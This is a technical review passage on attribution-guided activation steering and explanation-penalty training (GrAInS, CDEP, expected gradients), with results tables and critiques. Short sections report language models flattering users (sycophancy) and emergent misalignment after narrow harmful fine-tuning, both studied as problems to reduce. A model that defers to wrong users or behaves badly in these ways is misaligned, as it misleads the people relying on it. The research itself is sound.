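For language models, Nguyen and colleagues used 50 examples per dataset, three tokens in each set and five integration steps. This is well below the usual 20 to 300 steps, so the attributions are rough, but GrAInS uses only their ranking. Building the vectors for one dataset took 96 seconds on a single graphics card.

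The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, Toxigen tests for toxic content, and FaithEval tests whether the model follows a misleading or contradictory context. MMLU measures general knowledge and reasoning. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) steers with the average difference between activations for desired and undesired answers. ICV and NL-ITI are other steering methods.

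| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 51.19 | 68.00 | 69.27 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 40.67 | 58.78 | 69.93 | 67.69 |
| ICV | 39.67 | 59.07 | 68.65 | 69.18 |
| NL-ITI | 37.04 | 56.88 | 69.46 | 65.74 |
| CAA | 44.62 | 58.89 | 69.32 | 51.49 |
| GrAInS | 47.37 | 60.98 | 70.94 | 69.15 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, GrAInS also did best on TruthfulQA and Toxigen, raising TruthfulQA accuracy from 51.41 to 59.85 per cent. LoRA was slightly ahead on FaithEval (64.96 against 64.77). LoRA fine-tuning ran for only ten iterations at a low learning rate, so it might have done better with a longer run.

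The largest difference is in general ability. On Llama, GrAInS lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.12 percentage points and CAA lowered it by 17.78. Attribution probably explains little of this difference. Without the rescaling step, GrAInS's MMLU accuracy on Qwen fell from 74.29 to 70.65 per cent, which removes about a third of its lead over CAA. ICV, which Nguyen and colleagues cite for the rescaling, doesn't use attributions, yet it preserved MMLU accuracy slightly better than GrAInS on both models.

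For vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, each set contained 20 tokens drawn from both the words and the image patches. On MMHal-Bench, GrAInS reduced LLaVA-1.6-7B's hallucination rate from 62.4 to 51.4 per cent, compared with 56.5 per cent for LoRA. The reduction was smaller for Gemma-3-12B, from 46.8 to 44.2 per cent. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GrAInS reduced the rate from 52.3 to 47.3 per cent, but LoRA reduced it further, to 46.1 per cent.

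On SPA-VL, a visual safety dataset, Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. For LLaVA, this rose from 40.24 to 48.35 per cent. Restricting the choice to image patches gave 46.47 per cent, and restricting it to words gave 44.30. On 500 examples, the figure for the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 73.6 to 76.2 per cent, a net gain of 13 examples.

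The most common way GrAInS fails is by barely changing the answer. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a single steering strength, chosen on held-out examples, is too weak for some prompts.

### What the attribution step adds

To check the attributions, the researchers masked the selected tokens in TruthfulQA prompts and measured the preference again. In both language models, removing the most negative tokens substantially raised the preference for the better answer, and removing the most positive ones lowered it. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar check that masked the top-ranked tokens until the model's first choice was no longer the error. Rankings from two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded in every case, while those from plain gradients failed in some.

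These checks support the attributions as descriptions of particular prompts, but a steering vector must also work on new prompts that mostly lack the masked words. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by changing only how GrAInS chooses its tokens, and one of the variants chose them at random. The table shows the results for Llama.

| How GrAInS chose the tokens | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
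|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| At random | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Plain gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

Choosing tokens at random gained 2.73 points on average, compared with 9.67 for integrated gradients. The random tokens' share of the gain may be smaller, since the ablation lists the unsteered model's Toxigen accuracy as 48.10 per cent and the main results list it as 51.19. With the higher figure, the gains are 1.70 and 8.64 points. Either way, most of the improvement depends on choosing the right tokens, which is good evidence that the attributions matter. But only one result for random tokens is reported, so it is unclear how much another random draw would change it.

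The gain from random tokens is a little surprising. Two random sets don't differ systematically, so there is no obvious reason for the difference between their directions to favour truthful answers. Tuning the steering strength on held-out questions may explain some of the gain.

Other design choices mattered about as much as the attribution method. On Qwen's TruthfulQA questions, replacing the principal component with a plain average lowered accuracy from 59.85 to 56.17 per cent, just below CAA's 56.74. Steering only the last token of the prompt lowered accuracy to 53.86, and computing attributions for the probability of one answer, instead of the preference between two, lowered it to 57.02. Accuracy was highest with three tokens for Llama and five for Qwen, and declined when more were used.

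The position from which a method takes its activations also seems to matter. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed and found that changing the source activations substantially changed steering success in three models. The strongest signals came from states where the model was about to produce or continue the desired behaviour. GrAInS takes its activations from such a position, the final token of the input. The comparison with random tokens uses the same position, so position can't explain the advantage of integrated gradients.

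### A sycophancy test with a suspicious floor

The closest successor, by a separate team, applies the idea to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people who are wrong. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) added an invented expert's claim to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They used each of 285 questions three times, once with each wrong answer as the expert's claim. They tested five models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on six arrangements of the prompt.

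They first used integrated gradients to explain the model's chosen answer. In 29 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement, text about the expert received a larger share of the positive attribution in sycophantic answers than in correct ones. In four of the five models, the claim within that text also received more weight, relative to the expert's credentials, in sycophantic answers than in correct ones.

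The vector was the average change in the hidden state when the five highest-scoring tokens were masked in each of up to 50 sycophantic examples. Adding it at one layer reduced sycophancy in all 30 combinations. In the best case, the rate fell from 96.1 to 25.1 per cent.

A broken model could also produce a rate of 25 per cent. Suppose steering makes the model answer "A" to everything. The expert claims each wrong answer in turn, so the model agrees with one claim in three when the correct answer is B, C or D, and with none when it is A. With correct answers spread evenly over the four letters, the sycophancy rate is ¾ × ⅓ = 25 per cent. Choosing letters at random gives the same rate, while a model that answered every question correctly would score 0.

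At least nine of the 30 combinations ended with a sycophancy rate between 24 and 26 per cent, and none ended lower. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues interpret this floor as a sign that steering leads the models to a similar state in which they defer less to authority. A loss of the ability to answer would explain the floor at least as well, and only the accuracy after steering could distinguish the two explanations. Tuning may have encouraged such a loss, because it selected the layer and strength with the lowest sycophancy rate. Two models reached 13 and 15 per cent during tuning, but those rates were the best of 20 settings on just 72 examples.

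The published formula adds to the doubt because it adds a vector that one would expect to subtract. The vector is the original state minus the masked state, so it points towards the influence of the tokens that drove the sycophantic answers. Either the formula has the wrong sign or the vector reduces sycophancy in some other way, such as by disrupting the answer.

### One vector for every input?

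In an outside test of GrAInS, *AROMA* (Zhang, 2026) adapted the public code to Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and used it on 630 questions about the number of objects in a photograph. The model answered 198 correctly without steering and 201 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. With the steering strength set to 10, as in the code's demonstration, it answered only 92 correctly.

A second version, which Zhang adapted more heavily to counting, answered 247 questions correctly. But always answering "zero" would have been right 307 times, because unusually many of the questions asked about absent objects, so the improvement is weak evidence of better counting. The first version also isn't a strict replication, because it masked words but left the image intact and took its activation differences from a single layer.

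A fixed vector may also be poorly suited to counting, since some errors require a higher number and others a lower one. Zhang examined this with a different method, which acts on one attention head and is given the correct count as its target. On 112 wrong answers, pushing in a fixed direction reached the target in 15 per cent of cases, while recalculating the gradient after every small step, with the same step sizes, reached it in 81 per cent.

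A related method keeps the direction fixed but varies the strength. In *Steer Where It Matters*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the log-probability of each token in a model's answer with and without the image. Most tokens hardly change, but a few depend heavily on the image. They subtract the average activation at the least affected tokens from the average at the most affected ones, then take the first principal component of these differences over many examples. The comparison with and without the image is occlusion with the whole image as one feature, although it selects tokens in the answer instead of the prompt. The next table shows hallucination rates on the AMBER benchmark as they added the other parts of the method.

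| Version | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| Initial direction, fixed strength | 35.9 | 26.8 |
| Direction refined on human-corrected answers | 28.1 | 20.0 |
| Refined direction, strength adjusted at each token | 19.7 | 16.7 |

For LLaVA, the initial direction contributed only 0.5 of the 16.7 points. Most of the benefit came from training on human corrections and from steering more strongly where the image mattered more. Adjusting the steering strength requires a second forward pass for every token, which roughly doubles the time to generate an answer.

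Other methods use gradients while the model chooses its next word, instead of a steering vector. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (Wang, Shen et al., 2026) constrains that choice using gradient-based estimates of influence, and aims to reduce overreliance on the prompt and on earlier output. *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* combines attention weights with their gradients to measure how strongly the words already written affect the next one. It reports that hallucinations occur when this influence is low, and uses the measure to filter candidate words. Both methods calculate influence for each answer, so they don't need one direction that suits every input.

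## Can attributions be used in training to change what a network relies on?

GrAInS and similar methods change a network's activations each time it runs, without changing its weights. An engineer who knows that a feature is misleading can instead train the network not to rely on it. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. An explanation penalty adds a second term to that error, and this term grows with the attributions of the features the engineer has marked as irrelevant. The approach assumes that lowering a feature's attribution also lowers the network's reliance on it, which isn't always true.

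### Penalising gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the gradients of a network's output with respect to its inputs:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (A × gradient)² + a small penalty on large weights

For each feature of each training example, A is 1 if someone has marked the feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The penalty uses the gradient of the log-probabilities summed over the classes, and λ sets its strength. With λ = 10, a marked pixel with a gradient of 0.3 adds 0.9 to the loss, and an unmarked pixel adds nothing. Ross and colleagues shrank the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

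Their main test added a grey decoy square to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network that reached 96 per cent accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 55 per cent with the decoys added. When the researchers marked the decoys as irrelevant, its accuracy returned to its original level.

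λ is hard to choose using validation data because those data usually contain the same misleading feature, so a network that relies on it will still do well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the prediction error and the penalty are about equal. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

A gradient penalty can, however, miss a feature whose effect has saturated. Integrated gradients avoids this but needs a baseline and many steps per example, which makes training slow. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which replaces both with random sampling. For each training example x, it draws another example x′ as the baseline and a random α between 0 and 1, and computes

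score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)

A single draw is noisy, but the noise averages out over many training steps, so one extra gradient calculation per step is enough.

Erion and colleagues also used penalties to influence how scores relate to each other, including one that penalises differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels. On small photographs, a strong version of this penalty lowered accuracy from 93 to 85 per cent, but more than doubled accuracy when the researchers added heavy noise to the images. A weaker version lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point and gave modest protection against noise.

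### Penalising contextual decomposition scores

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used contextual decomposition for the penalty and called the method contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP). Its loss is

loss = Σᵢ (prediction error for example i) + λ × Σᵢ Σₛ |β(xᵢ, S) − target|

The prediction error is the usual cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. In the second term, S is a group of features that the user has chosen in example i, such as all the pixels of a patch. β(xᵢ, S) is the group's relevant part at the output, with one number per class, and the bars denote the sum over classes of the absolute differences from the target. The target is 0 for a group that the network should ignore. Rieger and colleagues also pass the scores through a softmax to make them easier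 to compare with the targets. Without this softmax, a patch with a target of 0 that adds 2.5 to the logit for "benign" and −1 to the logit for "malignant" has an explanation error of 3.5.

Training differentiates the loss with respect to every weight, so if the loss contains a gradient, that gradient must itself be differentiated. For a network that computes tanh(wx), the input gradient is w times the slope of tanh, so adjusting w requires the second derivative of tanh. β is calculated in the forward pass, so a loss that contains β needs only one normal backward pass.

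That doesn't always make CDEP faster. When Rieger and colleagues timed one pass through the training data on decoy digits, it took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty, 17.1 with CDEP and 17.8 with expected gradients. CDEP has the advantage when the engineer freezes a network's early layers and trains only the last few, because no gradients have to pass through the frozen layers.

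Singh and colleagues nevertheless repeated in 2021 that CDEP is often orders of magnitude faster than gradient-based penalties. In a supplement written after CDEP appeared, Erion and colleagues say its reported speed comes from freezing layers and computing scores in advance. When they trained a whole image network on skin photographs, expected gradients ran faster than CDEP and used less memory. They accept that CDEP is likely to be more efficient if the user penalises a few groups of features and trains only part of the network.

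They also object that CDEP needs a separate decomposition rule for each type of layer, whereas a gradient penalty works on any network that software can differentiate. They doubted that CDEP could handle attention, but Hsu and colleagues have since supplied rules for it.

### Patches, colours, race and pronouns

Rieger and colleagues' most realistic test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, 2,282 of them malignant. About half of the benign photographs contained a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. They located the patches automatically by colour and set the target attribution for those areas to 0. They started with a network trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layers.

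The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of malignant lesions the network found with the share of its "malignant" predictions that were correct.

| Training | F1, test images without patches | F1, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| No penalty, patched images excluded | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.61 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but leaving out the patched images achieved more than half of the gain. With three runs per method and standard deviations of up to 0.012, the remaining difference of 0.02 is small. The poor result for the gradient penalty is hard to interpret, because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and a very low learning rate, and prevented a wider search for good settings.

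CDEP is better suited to coloured digits. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted in the test images. The same pixels carry both colour and shape, so no region of the picture is irrelevant. Rieger and colleagues therefore penalised the scores of single pixels, which reveal colour but not shape, and did not penalise those of groups of pixels. Accuracy rose from 0.2 to 31.0 per cent. With the gradient penalty it stayed at 0.2 per cent. With expected gradients it reached 10 per cent, the same as guessing, but only because the network gave the same answer every time. CDEP was the only method that helped, but at 31 per cent accuracy the network had clearly not learned to ignore colour.

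In the fairness test, the network predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The researchers used the penalty to make race more important, hoping the network would learn how other features, such as age, relate to reoffending in each group. They measured how often the network wrongly labelled people who did not reoffend as high-risk.

| Training | Accuracy | Wrongly labelled, Black defendants | Wrongly labelled, white defendants |
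|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.8% | 47% | 22% |
| Race hidden | 68.5% | 44% | 23% |
| CDEP | 68.8% | 39% | 20% |

The gap between the groups narrowed from 25 to 19 percentage points, but the rate for Black defendants was still nearly twice as high.

For text, the researchers planted misleading words in film reviews and trained an LSTM on them. In the first version, every positive review contained "text" and every negative one "video". CDEP raised accuracy on unbiased reviews from 56.6 to 75.4 per cent. In the second, "the" and "a" indicated the label, and accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.2 per cent. In the third, "he" and "she" indicated the label in only 2 per cent of the reviews, and accuracy on test sentences with those pronouns rose from 64.2 to 78.0 per cent. All three results are well below the 86 to 87 per cent that LSTMs reached on the unaltered reviews.

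### A less favourable comparison

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six ways of correcting a network, including CDEP and the gradient penalty, on decoy digits, pictures of clothing with the same kind of decoy, and skin photographs. The table gives test accuracy for four of the methods. Counterexamples are copies of the training images in which random values replace the misleading region.

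| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy clothing | Skin images without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images without decoys | 98.8 | 89.1 | not available |
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

This agrees with the original CDEP paper's results on decoy digits, where CDEP reached 97.2 per cent accuracy and the gradient penalty reached 99.0. The decoys always sit in a corner, separate from the digit, so the gradient penalty can suppress the network's reliance on them without affecting anything useful.

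The larger gap on clothing may be partly a training problem. The network trained with CDEP classified only 89.8 per cent of its training images correctly, compared with 98.7 per cent for a network trained on images without decoys, so it had learned the clothes themselves less well. Friedrich and colleagues had to set λ to 1,000,000 for CDEP because its penalty was so small, and they report that such large values made training unstable.

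The skin results are the ones that conflict, and the choice of measure could explain much of the difference. About 89 per cent of the original photographs are benign, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a network finds malignant lesions. Rieger and colleagues used F1 scores and gave the two classes equal weight in training. In preliminary experiments, they also found that Adam, the training algorithm Friedrich and colleagues used, worked less well with this network.

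A later study, *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025), supports the explanation that the gradient penalty can look helpful or harmful depending on which measure is reported. It reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever predefined group of images the network handles worst. On skin photographs, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7 to 63.0 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 82.0 to 72.5 per cent.

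Friedrich and colleagues' more serious finding, from a sanity check, was that CDEP improved accuracy even with arbitrary masks, which covered neither the digit nor the decoy and so should not have helped. On decoy digits, CDEP gained 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, while the gradient penalty gained 3.3 and 19.9. On clothing, CDEP gained 12.2 points with arbitrary masks and 18.4 with correct ones. Much of CDEP's benefit in these tests therefore didn't depend on the masks marking the decoy. A very strong penalty on any part of the border may weaken filters that the network uses in every corner, but the experiment didn't test this.

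On the decoy tasks, training with counterexamples did nearly as well as the gradient penalty or slightly better, and took about a third of the time. But counterexamples need more complete annotations. When the masks covered only half of each decoy, the gain from counterexamples on clothing fell from 29.4 to 3.4 points, while the gain from the gradient penalty was still 24.2 points.

### How a feature can escape the penalty

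A network can reduce a penalty without giving up the forbidden feature. Suppose a decoy's brightness d is always 0 or 1 in the training images, and the network adds this amount to a logit:

4(3d² − 2d³)

The slope is 24d(1 − d), which is zero at d = 0 and d = 1. The gradient penalty is therefore zero on every training image, yet changing the decoy from 0 to 1 raises the logit by 4. Expected gradients would detect this dependence because it samples slopes between training examples.

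CDEP has a different gap because its ReLU rule for image networks sets any negative β to 0. A network could use a skin patch to suppress a unit that signals malignancy, and the penalty would not include that effect at that unit. None of these experiments shows whether trained networks do this.

Friedrich and colleagues found that each penalty works best on the attributions it targets. They used three methods to measure how much of the decoy area received an above-average attribution. The table shows the percentages for decoy digits.

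| Training | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 |

Training with the gradient penalty removed the decoy from gradient maps but not from LIME's. The penalized network was still as accurate on images with random decoys as a network trained without decoys, so the decoys cannot have affected its answers much. The scores LIME still gave the decoys may be due more to LIME than to the network.

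The results on skin photographs are more worrying. CDEP reduced the Grad-CAM figure for the patches from 35.2 to 5.4 per cent, but the LIME figure rose from 63.6 to 67.4 per cent. Accuracy was still 92.3 per cent on the test set whose benign images had patches and 87.9 per cent on the one without patches, almost the same gap as without any correction. Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks still used the patches, although the benign images with patches could also be easier to classify for other reasons.

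One remedy is to penalise the gradient around each training example as well as at the example itself. Ghitu and colleagues penalise the largest gradient with respect to the marked features that occurs when those features change by up to a distance ε. If the gradient never exceeds 0.1 within a distance of 0.5, moving the feature by 0.5 changes the output by at most 0.05. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so they estimate it by random sampling or by searching for changes that make the gradient large, or they calculate an upper limit. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

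| Penalty | Decoy digits | Skin images | Plant images | Film reviews with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 0.1 |
| Gradient at the example only | 85.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 64.7 |
| Largest sampled gradient | 88.9 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 74.0 |
| Largest gradient found by search | 89.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 83.0 |
| Upper limit on the gradient | 94.7 | 71.5 | 82.3 | not tested |

All the versions beat the ordinary gradient penalty on average, but none was best everywhere, and some results varied greatly between runs. For example, the standard deviation with random sampling was 29 points on plant images. The guarantee from the upper limit covers only changes smaller than ε, so it may not apply to replacing a dark decoy with a bright one.

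The most direct test of whether a network still relies on a forbidden feature is to change that feature in new examples and see whether the answers change. For skin photographs, one could remove patches from benign images and paste them onto malignant ones. Attributions from a method not used in training are a useful second check. A training run with deliberately wrong masks shows whether an improvement came from the annotations or just from having a penalty.

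### Penalties and masks for language models

Marking misleading words by hand is laborious, so Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) used the model's own attributions to choose them in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer that processes whole texts, on three kinds of reviews or posts and tested it on a fourth. During fine-tuning, they scored each text's tokens with gradient × input at the model's last layer and penalised the squared scores of the top quarter.

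The hardest test was moving from long reviews to tweets. Averaged over eight runs, the gap in F1 between the training domains and the tweets was 0.244 with this method and 0.261 when the researchers chose tokens at random. This suggests that the method helps, but it isn't conclusive. On the three easier transfers, random tokens worked about as well. A competing method that doesn't use attributions had a slightly smaller gap on tweets, 0.238.

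The selection rule may limit the benefit, because a high score shows only that a token mattered to the prediction. Harkare and colleagues describe the penalised tokens as potentially spurious, but a legitimate word such as "wonderful" in a favourable review could easily be in the top quarter. They also found no meaningful correlation between how much a model's attributions shifted between domains and how well it transferred, though they had hoped to use the shift to predict transfer.

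Attributions can also guide training without a penalty term, by selecting which tokens to mask. *TAME* (2026) applies this to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on narrow harmful data makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The highest-scoring tokens in the harmful medical advice were mostly words that made it sound more certain than it should have, such as "completely", "safe" and "unnecessary", rather than medical terms. Masking the top 40 per cent of tokens reduced misaligned answers 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while masking the same number at random didn't reduce them. This is much stronger evidence than the sentiment results that the choice of tokens mattered, although masking 40 per cent of the data is a heavy intervention.

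*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* proposes a gentler use as future work. Training on preferred and rejected answers would give more weight to the tokens that cause the difference between them.

### Changing the weights or the activations

A penalty changes the weights, so its effect lasts and adds no computation when the network runs, and nobody has to mark the misleading feature in new inputs. But the engineer can't switch the effect off for inputs where the feature is useful. Suppressing an internal feature while the network runs is easy to reverse, and can be restricted to inputs where a detector finds the misleading feature, as in Bareeva and colleagues' work on skin lesions.

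Engineers can sometimes add a penalty to an already trained network instead of training a new one. Friedrich and colleagues let networks learn to rely on decoys for 50 rounds of training before applying the corrections. The gradient penalty recovered the lost accuracy after a sharp initial drop, but CDEP did not.

Further training can also teach a network another shortcut. By a rough count, rulers appeared in 13 per cent of Rieger and colleagues' malignant photographs and 5 per cent of the benign ones. The CDEP penalty covered only the patches, so the network trained with it still learned to use the rulers, as the unpenalised network did. If the weights are fixed when someone suppresses a feature, the network can't learn a new shortcut or a better rule. The lack of a better rule may be one reason why Bareeva and colleagues' correction reduced one network's accuracy on clean photographs so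 much when they applied it to every image.
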